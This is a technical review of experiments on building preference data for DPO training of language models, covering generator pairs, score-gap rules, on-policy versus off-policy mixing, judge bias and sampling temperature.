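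Curci and colleagues blame spurious features, in line with the propositions described earlier. During training they measured how often the model's implicit score was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. This share was about 27% higher on single-pair data than on the original data, but benchmark scores didn't improve correspondingly. The responses were evidently easy for the model to tell apart, which is consistent with it relying on style, but a large and obvious difference in quality would also make the labels easy to learn.

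Length can't be the whole explanation. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, the chosen response was typically 510 to 723 characters longer than the rejected one. In the OLMo 2 pairs, it was typically the same length or slightly shorter, but OLMo2-1B-SFT still got worse.

Formatting is a better candidate. In the classifier test described earlier, formatting separated chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems fairly well for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and perfectly for another pair. With the second pair, the trained model could use formatting to get every label right on these problems without checking any arithmetic.

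Curci and colleagues don't report the classifier's result for the original data, so it is unclear how much less the formatting reveals there, or whether the difference is large enough to account for five points. Removing the features and retraining would have settled the question. They considered doing this but found it impractical because the relevant features vary by domain.

### Nine generators without a judge

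If a single pair of models works poorly because the two are easy to tell apart, using more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tested this with nine models, sorted into three tiers by scores on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP (a test of writing short programs). The top tier included Gemma 2 27B, the middle tier Mistral-7B, and the bottom tier Qwen2 0.5B. For each prompt, they drew two tiers at random and one model from each, and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen.

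| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Nine generators, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The average improved for three of the four models, but it stayed well below the result with the judged data. For the first two models, using the nine generators closed a little over a third of the gap.

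Most of the improvement came from IFEval, where using nine generators raised scores by 2.3 to 9.1 points. Over the other six benchmarks, scores were about 0.4 points higher than with single pairs for the first two models, and 1.1 and 0.3 points lower for the others. IFEval scores had helped determine which models wrote the chosen responses, so those responses probably followed instructions better than the rejected ones. This could explain the gain on IFEval even if diversity had no benefit.

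The design also leaves a shortcut open. The top-tier models wrote only chosen responses, the bottom-tier models wrote only rejected ones, and the middle-tier models wrote both. Every pair includes at least one model from the top or bottom tier, so anyone who can recognize the nine models can always tell which response was chosen. Nine styles are harder to learn than two, but the bias disappears only if the same model sometimes wins and sometimes loses within a domain, as can happen when a judge chooses the better response.

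A smaller version of the test used only models from the single-pair experiments, mixed across families. Mixing them beat the average single pair by 0.2 to 0.4 points for three models and made no real difference for the fourth. This comparison is cleaner because both sides use the same generators, and the benefit it shows is modest.

### Is it the judge or the pool?

Unlike single-pair data, the original OLMo 2 data uses both a judge and a larger pool. The table shows which combinations the two groups tried.

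| | Label from model size or benchmark rank | Label from a judge |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of generators | Geng and colleagues; Curci and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
| Many generators | Curci and colleagues | both, as the baseline |

Geng and colleagues tested a judge on one pair of models by having GPT-4o relabel the responses of Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Its labels matched those based on model size in 80.5% of cases. The trained model's average score was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size-based labels, so the judge brought no overall benefit. The TruthfulQA score rose by almost five points, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell, probably because GPT-4o tends to pick long responses and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer.

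This result is also evidence about whether spurious features such as formatting hurt the model's performance. After relabelling, the smaller model wrote the chosen response in about one pair in five. If GPT-4o's choices were unrelated to formatting, relabelling would shrink the average formatting difference between chosen and rejected responses to 0.805 − 0.195 = 61% of its former size. This should have helped if formatting had been hurting the model's performance. Relabelling didn't help, which suggests that formatting wasn't hurting performance, at least for this pair of generators, unless GPT-4o's own biases cancelled the benefit.

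As described above, Curci and colleagues closed part of the gap by adding a pool without a judge. But nobody has compared a judge's labels with labels based on rank for the same set of responses from a large pool. The two groups also used different models, so their results can't simply be added together. Researchers only partly know how much of the advantage of judged data comes from the judge and how much from the pool.

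A judge probably matters more on tasks where model size is a poor guide to which response is better. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* compared labels based on size with reference answers. In pairs where only one response matched the reference, the larger model had written the matching response 84.5 to 89.1% of the time on tasks where an agent had to use tools, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Only around a fifth of the pairs could be checked this way, because in most of the others both answers were wrong. In the same experiments, using the pair of ZeroSearch models mentioned earlier lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer.

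Curci and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 developers, who combined both kinds of ranking for their Instruct model, found neither strictly better. This agrees with the relabelling experiment, where each kind of label did better on different benchmarks. A dataset that combines both kinds also has more than two generators, so the benefit may not come from the labels alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

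| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main trained models | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, OLMo-2-7B-SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT and six chat models |
| Single pairs | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 | Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 |
| Decoding | most likely token each time, at least for the Llama pair | temperature 0.2, top-p 0.9 |
| Responses that hit the length limit | kept | discarded |
| Amount of training | 100,000 to 264,806 pairs, in batches of 32 | 1,000 batches of 128 |
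| Learning rates for single pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | extended down to 10⁻⁸ |
| Choice of final run | best settings, then best of five seeds | best settings on separate validation data |
| Benchmarks | 11 | 7, or 4 for OLMo2-1B-SFT |

The results conflict most for the two OLMo 2 models. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT on responses by Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B and reached an average of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original OLMo 2 data. Curci and colleagues trained the 1B model on prompts from the same family of datasets and found a gap of five points.

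The benchmarks don't explain the difference between the two studies, since both used IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH (or a 500-question part of it). On these four, the 7B model gained 6.1 points from the single pair and 7.0 from the original data, while the 1B model lost 0.1 points with the single pair and gained 4.8 with the original data. Decoding is also an unlikely cause, since sampling at a temperature of 0.2 is close to always taking the most likely token. Picking the best of five seeds can raise a score by a few tenths of a point, which is too little to explain a gap of about five points.

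The generators are a more promising explanation. In both OLMo 2 pairs, the rejected responses came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the model being trained, OLMo2-1B-SFT. The finished model scores 67.5% on GSM8K, compared with 51.9% for the SFT model, so the training steered the model away from answers that were often better than its own. Gemma 2 9B is stronger still. This resembles the failure with 72B over 32B. In the most successful experiment with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, by contrast, the model that wrote the rejected responses averaged 11 points lower than the trained model. The obvious test would be to train OLMo2-1B-SFT with Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, which no one has tried.

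To prevent a bias, Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the length limit, which may also have mattered. Small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the limit, and Geng and colleagues kept such responses. When they paired chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B with rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the chosen responses averaged 777 tokens and the rejected ones 1,318. Endless repetition is a fault that a model can learn to avoid, so discarding these cases may have removed some of the useful difference between chosen and rejected responses.

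The studies also differ in the amount of training. With a batch size of 32, training on 100,000 pairs takes at least 3,125 updates, more than three times the 1,000 in the other study. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data needed lower learning rates than the original data because higher rates often severely damaged the model. A low rate and few updates leave a model close to where it started, which may explain why many of the changes were smaller than a point. Neither study tested whether more updates would have produced real gains or only more damage.

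The two studies' results for finished chat models are closer than their conclusions suggest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 0.4 points when it was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model. In the other study, single pairs added 0.1 to 0.8 points on average to the four chat models tested with all five. Single pairs produced large gains only in models that had been through SFT but not yet through preference training. Among those models, the pairs failed only for OLMo2-1B-SFT.

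## Experiments on choosing the two responses of each pair

After a judge has scored several responses to a prompt, the builder must choose two of them to form a pair. He et al. tested this step more fully than anyone else covered here. In each run, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 30,000 pairs, varying only the rule for selecting the pairs. Their pool had 17 open models, including the one being trained. Each prompt received eight responses, four sampled on-policy at a high temperature and four from outside models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct again scored each response from 0 to 9.

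### From eight scores to a pair

Suppose the four on-policy responses to the Moon prompt score 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the four off-policy responses score 9, 7, 6 and 3. The eight responses make 28 possible pairs. Three are ties between responses that score 7, which leaves 25 pairs with a winner. The table shows which of those 25 pairs each rule allows.

| Rule | Pairs from the Moon prompt |
|---|---|
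| Best over a random lower response | 9 over any one of the other seven |
| Best over worst | 9 over 3 |
| Gap of 1 | 8 pairs, such as 9 over 8 |
| Gap of 2 or 3 | 11 pairs, such as 9 over 7 |
| Gap of 4 or more | 6 pairs, such as 8 over 3 |
| Chosen response scores at least 8 | 13 pairs |
| Off-policy responses only | 9 over 7, 6 and 3; 7 over 6 and 3; 6 over 3 |
| On-policy responses only | 8 over both 7s and 5; both 7s over 5 |
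| One on-policy response (here the 8) against each off-policy one | 9 over 8; 8 over 7, 6 and 3 |

The first rule, which the binarized UltraFeedback uses, can produce a pair of two excellent responses (9 over 8) or a pair in which one response is obviously worse (9 over 3). He and colleagues recommend a gap of 2 or 3, a chosen score of at least 8, and one response from each source. Only three of the 25 pairs meet all these conditions: the off-policy 9 over either on-policy 7, and the on-policy 8 over the off-policy 6.

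Some developers still use simpler rules. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of language models, describes a best-over-worst rule applied only to responses from the SFT model. For the Moon prompt, this rule chooses the on-policy response that scored 8 and rejects the one that scored 5. If several responses share the lowest score, the developers use up to two of them as rejected responses, so one prompt can supply two pairs. They also exclude pairs in which one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, such as a pair of 120 and 70 tokens. The chosen response could still be slightly longer in every remaining pair, because the limit restricts only the size of the length difference.

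### How large the gap should be

He and colleagues compared pairs with a gap of 1, a gap of 2 or 3, and a gap of at least 4. The middle group gave the best average, 1.29 points above the small gaps and 5.42 points above the large ones, so avoiding large gaps mattered much more than avoiding small ones. The contrast was greater on Arena-Hard, where the middle group led the small gaps by only 0.2 points but the large ones by 11.8.

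They suggest that large gaps make the comparison too easy and lead to overfitting. Another possible explanation is that the trained model learned to recognize the style of one generator, Phi-3-mini, which may have written many of the rejected responses in this group. With a gap of at least 4 on this scale, the rejected response can score at most 5. Phi-3-mini averaged 3.59, while every other model averaged at least 5.45.

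The results in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggest the opposite, although the paper trained the same model. With the chosen response fixed, a larger gap between the two responses helped slightly on UltraFeedback, as described earlier. It also helped with 4,603 prompts from OpenAssistant, where pairing the best response with the worst scored 20.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and pairing it with the second-best scored 19.6. The paper also cites Khaki and colleagues, who found that best-over-worst and best-over-random pairs performed about equally well on several tasks.

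The two studies measured gaps on different scales. He and colleagues used whole points from a judge, and the other study used a reward model whose "large" gaps averaged about 3.5 units. There is no reason to think that a point equals a unit, so a builder can't transfer a gap of 2 or 3 to another judge. He and colleagues balanced the number of pairs across their three groups but don't report holding the scores of the chosen responses constant, so the groups may differ in more than the gap.

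One remedy is to measure gaps relative to the spread of scores for each prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selects the best response, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, and each way is used to build a separate dataset. In the Moon example, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so pairing the 9 with the 3 gives a gap of roughly 3.5 standard deviations, and pairing the 9 with the 7 gives a gap of a little over one.

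### How good both responses should be

Responses that score 9 and 7 have the same gap as responses that score 3 and 1. To test whether it matters how high the scores are, He and colleagues made three groups of pairs with the same distribution of gaps. The chosen response scored at least 8 in the first group, exactly 7 in the second, and at most 6 in the third. Training on the first group gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on the third, and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard.

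The difference is large, but it compares the best of the three groups with the worst. The trained model's own responses averaged 6.69, so the chosen responses in the third group were usually worse than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters mainly when it is below that of the model's own responses. The third group also contains all the pairs from prompts that no model answered well, perhaps because the prompts were vague.

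Another experiment by He and colleagues better shows how much a builder can gain. They started from unrestricted pairs and added one rule at a time, with 14,000 pairs in each dataset. Restricting the gap raised the average over five benchmarks from 42.15 to 42.60, a gain small enough that a new random seed might produce it. Also requiring high scores raised the average to 43.96, a further gain of about 1.4 points.

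Because the gaps were the same in all three groups, the rejected responses improved along with the chosen ones, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. The evidence in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests that the chosen response matters more. On the OpenAssistant prompts, the researchers always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 15.2 when the second-worst response was chosen and 20.9 when the best one was.

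Poor chosen responses also made the model worse at following constraints. Its IFEval score was 74.3 before training, 66.5 after training on pairs with the second-worst response chosen over the worst, and 72.3 after training on pairs with the best chosen over the worst. So a preference dataset can reduce a skill even when every label in it is correct.

### Whether to include the model's own responses

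He and colleagues also compared four ways of mixing on-policy and off-policy responses:

- Pairs of two off-policy responses.
- Pairs from a set of one on-policy and four off-policy responses, so that four of the ten possible pairs include the on-policy one.
- Pairs of one on-policy and one off-policy response.
- Pairs of two on-policy responses.

All four datasets had the same distribution of gaps. Pairing an on-policy response with an off-policy one worked best, beating off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and on-policy pairs by 2.56. In the experiment that added one rule at a time, mixing the sources raised the average by 0.65 points.

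Response quality is unlikely to explain the difference, because the judge gave the 16 outside models an average score of 6.45, slightly below the trained model's 6.69. The outside responses probably helped because of their variety.

Lambert and colleagues ran a similar comparison for Tülu 3, using prompts from its SFT data. One dataset contained only off-policy responses. In another, each pair had one response from the 8B SFT model and one from an outside model. A third combined the two kinds of pairs so that each model contributed equally. They report that including on-policy responses improved the overall average over using only off-policy ones. None of the datasets contained pairs of two on-policy responses, so the result supports mixing on-policy and off-policy responses rather than using on-policy responses alone. The subset built this way makes up only about 7% of the final 8B mix.

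*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) confirmed the benefit of mixing on-policy and off-policy data in experiments with the same SFT model and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The off-policy data consisted of two existing responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the on-policy data consisted of new responses sampled from the trained model. A reward model chose the winner in both cases. In a third dataset, responses came from either source with equal probability. Every method used the same number of pairs.

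Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, compared the two sources on three other models, also with UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows how many length-adjusted points each model gained on AlpacaEval 2.

| Trained model | Off-policy | On-policy | Equal mix | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | +5.7 | +6.7 | +12.1 | Li and Khashabi |
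| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +3.5 | +2.9 | +5.1 | Li and Khashabi |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | – | Sun and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | +12.7 | +5.6 | – | Sun and colleagues |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | – | Sun and colleagues |

Whether on-policy or off-policy responses work better depends on the model. On-policy responses were three times as effective as off-policy ones for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but less than half as effective for Zephyr. An equal mix of the two beat either source alone on both models that Li and Khashabi trained, and again with prompts and responses from HelpSteer2. On eight other benchmarks, the mix raised the average for Tülu-3-8B-SFT by 1.4 points, while off-policy data raised it by 0.3 and on-policy data did not change it.

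Sun and colleagues attribute their results to the model's stage of training. They think a model with little preference training first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits more from high-quality responses of its own. Consistent with this, after Zephyr had one round of training on off-policy pairs, a second off-policy round added 3.0 points, while an on-policy round added 12.5. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by contrast, did best with two on-policy rounds.

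The quality of the outside responses probably matters too. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that Mistral-Base learned more from response pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than from its own pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, on-policy pairs worked better even though the outside model was strong.

The most recent of these comparisons, in *CroCo*, favours on-policy data. The pairs that barely improved EuroLLM-9B came from aya-3B, yet aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the responses matters, not their quality. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, since a 3B model's responses may be good enough to improve that model but too weak to improve a 9B model. Comparing against responses from an outside model as strong as EuroLLM-9B would have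 tested it better.

Whether on-policy or off-policy data works better also depends on the type of task. Li and Khashabi divided the AlpacaEval 2 prompts by topic. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy data scored higher than off-policy data by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lower by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Each topic contains few prompts, so these figures are rough, but a builder might still use more on-policy responses for mathematics and code than for creative writing.

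Li and Khashabi also tried several ways to select off-policy pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Selecting the pairs with the highest combined reward generally worked better than selecting those with the largest reward gap, the least similar responses, or the responses that the trained model was most likely to write. He and colleagues likewise concluded that good responses matter more than a large difference between them. Keeping only the best 40% of the off-policy pairs and mixing them with an equal number of on-policy pairs improved the results further.

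### When the source predicts the label

In a mixed pair, either the on-policy or the off-policy response can be the chosen one. He and colleagues tested two datasets in which the chosen response always came from the same source. In one, every chosen response was a high-scoring on-policy response and every rejected response was a low-scoring off-policy one. In the other, the chosen responses were high-scoring and off-policy, and the rejected ones were low-scoring and on-policy. Both datasets had as many on-policy responses as the mixed one. The table also includes the scores of the SFT model before preference training.

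| Pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| On-policy always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| On-policy always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

He and colleagues describe the last result as "catastrophic alignment collapse". The training failed, but "collapse" overstates the result. The loss of 13.5 points relative to the mixed data is severe, but the average was only one point below the SFT model's. Compared with the SFT model, the trained model did slightly better on Arena-Hard, the same on WildBench, and 5 points worse on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions with checkable answers.

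The test comes closer than the single-pair experiments to showing that a predictable source is harmful. All three datasets have the same trained model, judge and share of on-policy responses, but they differ in whether the source reveals the label. A model can pick up the source from simple clues such as length. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 318 tokens per response, and 14 of the 16 outside models averaged more.

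However, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Always pairing high-scoring with low-scoring responses may have produced larger gaps within pairs than in the mixed data, and large gaps had lowered scores in the earlier experiment. That could explain part of the loss in both datasets, but it can't easily explain the 7.5-point difference between them. The high sampling temperature might explain that difference, because some low-scoring on-policy responses may contain errors that the model rarely makes at normal settings, and learning to avoid them would be of little use.

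According to He and colleagues, DPO fails in the last case because it keeps lowering the probability of the model's own outputs. But rejecting the model's own responses can't be harmful in itself. They were also always the rejected ones in an experiment from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, described earlier, and the same SFT model nearly tripled its AlpacaEval 2 score there. Its GSM8K score also rose, from 76.8 to 79.7, while its IFEval score stayed about the same.

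The important difference may be that the second study generated new rejected responses throughout training. Suppose the chosen responses use bullet points and the model initially doesn't. In a fixed dataset, the rejected responses never have bullet points, so the model can keep lowering the loss by using more and more of them. If the rejected responses come from the current model, they gain bullet points as the model does, and bullet points stop predicting the label. The chosen responses in that study were also the best of five, which may have helped.

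A small number of fixed pairs with on-policy rejected responses can also help. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a 10% share of on-policy data, used as rejected responses, improved the AlpacaEval 2 score, and a 20% share worked about as well.

Pairing an on-policy response with one from an outside model is therefore not enough, because the on-policy response also needs to win some of the time. The trained model in He and colleagues' experiment was about as good as the average outside model, so each side probably won often. If the pool contained only much stronger models, an impartial judge would reject nearly every on-policy response, and the dataset would resemble the worst one in the table. A builder can easily check for this by counting how often the on-policy response wins. If it almost never does, the builder can add weaker models to the pool or include some pairs of two on-policy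 responses.

### How the judge affects the choice

All of these rules depend on the scores. He and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining them, and the simplest, having the judge score each response in a separate request, worked best. The model trained this way averaged 43.45 over five benchmarks. When the judge saw two responses together and scored both, the average was 41.47, even though the researchers averaged the scores over both orders. Adding a list of detailed questions about the task lowered the average to 40.33. Scoring single responses also worked best with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and with UltraFeedback prompts, though with UltraFeedback the lead was only one point.

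This result goes against the design of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 saw all four responses at once so that its ratings would be comparable. He and colleagues suspect that two responses in one request overload the judge's context. They didn't test four responses per request or a judge as strong as GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that UltraFeedback's labels would have been better if GPT-4 had rated each response in a separate request.

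Using a single score at temperature 0 produced a model 1.9 points better than using the average of five scores at temperature 1. Labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also produced a better model than labels from a specialized reward model, by 1.4 points, although the reward model scored much higher on RewardBench (94.3 against 84.0). A judge's RewardBench rank therefore doesn't reliably predict how good a model trained on its labels will be.

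*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on data from a related model, and that this bias is harder to detect than other known biases of judges. It counts the judge and the model that generated the data as related if they are the same model, if one derives from the other, or if they belong to the same family.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored the responses, was also one of the 17 models in the pool that He and colleagues used, and its own responses have the highest average score, 7.13. That may be deserved, since Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 72B are just behind at 7.11 and 7.05. The trained model is also based on Llama 3.1. But the findings on gaps, high scores and mixed sources held when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the scoring, so bias toward Llama models is unlikely to explain them.

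The bias is a bigger concern for the comparisons between on-policy and off-policy data. Many of them evaluate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, and take their off-policy responses from UltraFeedback, some of which GPT-4 wrote. A model trained on those responses may score higher partly because it has learned to write like the judge. If so, these studies overstate the value of off-policy data.

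## Decoding settings and the number of samples per prompt

A rule for choosing pairs can only use the sampled responses. Sampling a model twice at temperature 0.2 will produce a very different set of responses to the Moon prompt than sampling the same model eight times at 1.5.

### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature $T$ and turns them into probabilities:

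$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose a response to the Moon prompt begins "The Moon has phases because", and only three tokens can come next: "sunlight" with a logit of 2, "we" with 1 and "Earth's" with 0. The last would lead into the mistaken explanation about the Earth's shadow.

| Temperature | "sunlight" | "we" | "Earth's" |
|---|---|---|---|
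| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

With a top-p of 0.9 at temperature 1, the first two tokens together reach 0.91, so the sampler drops "Earth's" and rescales the others to 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2 the first two reach only 0.81, so the same top-p lets "Earth's" back in. At 0.2, "sunlight" passes 0.9 alone and becomes the only option. (This assumes that the sampler applies temperature first, as most do.)

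Curci and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.9. These settings allow the less likely of two candidate tokens only if the other is less than about 1.55 times as likely.

### What temperature does to a pair

Low temperatures make samples from one model nearly identical. In the example, two samples pick the same token 51% of the time at temperature 1 and 98.7% of the time at 0.2. They agree on ten such choices in a row 0.1% of the time at temperature 1 and 87% of the time at 0.2. A judge who sees four near-copies of one Moon response has few differences to rank them by.

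This matters less when different models write the two responses, because two models usually answer differently even with greedy decoding, which Geng and colleagues used for their Llama pair.

In single-pair data, however, a low temperature can widen stylistic differences between the generators. Suppose a single token decides whether a response uses bullet points, and the chosen model gives that token a probability of 60% and the rejected model 40%. At temperature 1, a guess at the label based on bullet points is right 60% of the time. At 0.2, the probabilities become 88% and 12%, and the guess is right 88% of the time. Real stylistic habits depend on the prompt and on more than one token, so the effect is probably smaller, but it is a reason to measure spurious features at the temperature the builder will use.

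High temperatures make errors more likely at each token, and the risk accumulates over a response. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, a 200-token response has an 18% chance of containing at least one. At 1% per token, the chance is 87%. Li and Khashabi sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperatures of 0.7, 2 and 3, and reward-model scores fell as the temperature rose. According to the theory in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), lower-quality samples weaken DPO, because frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal.

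Picking the best of many samples can hide how much a high temperature degrades the responses. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports that a single answer from Qwen3-0.6B was correct 50% of the time at temperature 2.0 and 15% at 2.9. With 16 attempts, at least one was correct 76% of the time at 2.0 and 55% at 2.9. A builder who checks only the chosen responses might think that 2.9 is usable, even though the rejected responses are full of mistakes that the model would rarely make at an ordinary temperature.

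### Length caps

A response that reaches the maximum length is cut off, and the judge will usually mark it down for being incomplete. The cap can therefore cause the more thorough response to be rejected. A generator that writes longer answers than the others will receive most of these penalties. In Geng and colleagues' data, for example, responses by Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 709 tokens, so a cap of 512 would have cut off many of them.

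A low limit on response tokens is a particular risk for models that reason before answering. *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026) explains that the limit also covers the reasoning, so the response can end before the answer begins.

Curci and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode and allowed up to 2,048 new tokens. They discarded truncated responses, which avoids penalizing responses for hitting the cap but also removes prompts that need long answers. It is worth counting how many responses each generator loses this way.

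Training can further limit response length. *InCo-DPO* capped the prompt and response at 2,048 tokens combined, so a 1,500-token prompt left room for only 548 response tokens, even if the sampled response was longer.

A length cap isn't a good way to prevent length bias, because two responses can both be under the cap and still differ greatly in length. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs for *Olmo 3*, the responses differed by at least 538 tokens, and in a fifth of the pairs from a strong and a weak model, they differed by at least 564. The developers' length control during preference tuning made the model's answers much shorter but somewhat reduced its performance.

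### Why the same settings affect models differently

Suppose a second model has the same top tokens as the one in the example, but with logits of 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 it samples "sunlight" 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the first model. Its output would be as varied as the first model's only at temperature 2. Setting every generator to temperature 1 will therefore produce more variety, and more errors, from some than from others.

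*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that the benefit of min-p sampling at temperature 1.3 varied widely between models. Min-p, which removes tokens that are much less likely than the top one, improved Llama-3.1-8B by 32.5 points, Mistral-7B by 8.5 and Qwen2.5-7B by 2.0. Presumably the Llama model gained most because unlikely tokens had harmed it most. In a preference dataset sampled at 1.3 without min-p, that model would look much worse than it is.

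Chat templates can also cause models to be treated unequally. A chat model is trained on conversations with special markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends, and every model family has its own markers. If a builder sends a model bare text or another family's markers, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering, or fail to stop until it reaches the token limit. A judge will rank these responses low, and the dataset will contain pairs that mostly teach the trained model to avoid formatting errors. Some templates also insert a default system prompt, so two models that seem to have received the same input may have had different instructions.

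The builder can also write the system prompt. *TaP* (2025) gave 65 models the same one, which makes the models the main difference between responses. UltraFeedback instead drew a random principle for each response. That adds variety even at a low temperature, but a judge may then be comparing two instructions as much as two models. A model told to be brief may also win with a two-sentence answer, and if the builder leaves the system prompt out of the training data, the trained model learns to be brief when nobody asked for it.

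To get varied responses from one model, Li and Khashabi asked it for a response unlike all its previous ones, for instance in tone, strategy, conciseness or structure. Such a request changes the whole approach of an answer, whereas a high temperature adds randomness to each token.

### Settings in published work

The best-known example of regenerated UltraFeedback data comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) in *SimPO*, which introduced a variant of DPO without a reference model. They worried that UltraFeedback's responses were too unlike those of the finished chat models they were training, so they kept the prompts and had each model write five new responses at temperature 0.8. PairRM, a small ranking model, scored the responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs with plain DPO raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 40.3.

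Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original responses for models that had only been through SFT. They didn't train the same model on each set of responses, so their results don't show how much the new responses helped. Sun and colleagues did make that comparison for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and on-policy responses gave much better results.

| Work | Temperature | Top-p | Maximum new tokens | Responses per prompt |
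|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curci and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2,048 | one from each of two models |
| Geng and colleagues, controlled test | greedy | no effect | – | one from each of two models |
| Meng and colleagues | 0.8 | – | – | 5 |
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | 0.8 | – | – | 5 to 400 |
| *InCo-DPO*, on-policy data | 0.8 | – | – | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.95 | – | 64 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.7 | 0.9 | – | 2 |

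A dash means the description of the sampling step gives no value. UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are missing because none of them states a temperature or top-p for that step. The values may appear in their released code.

Most of the studies that sample repeatedly from one model use a temperature of 0.7 or 0.8. The much lower values come from studies in which two different models write the responses.

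Some studies vary the settings within a prompt. *iREPO* (2024) lists temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 for three responses, with a cap of 512 tokens. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) gave each of 16 responses to an UltraFeedback prompt its own temperature, to train a component that picks the temperature. Varying the temperature makes sense when the model should learn about it, but is a nuisance in an ordinary preference dataset. If responses sampled at 1.0 lose more often than those at 0.8, signs of the higher temperature start to predict the label, as a generator's style does in single-pair data.

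### Experiments that vary the temperature

Researchers rarely test how the temperature used to generate data affects the trained model. *InCo-DPO* did so with Gemma-2-9B-it. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the first four tokens of each response, and Gemma wrote the rest. A reward model scored five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the preference pair.

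| Temperature | Reward gap within pairs | Consistency with the trained model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6 |

The consistency column measures how likely the trained model is to write the response's tokens itself. As the temperature rises, the responses become easier to tell apart but less typical of the model, and *InCo-DPO* attributes the peak at 0.7 to a balance between the two. This is plausible, but the scores differ by only 1.8 points, which is weak evidence for a peak. The borrowed first tokens made more difference, as the model scored 71.9 with them in the main comparison and 68.4 with purely on-policy responses.

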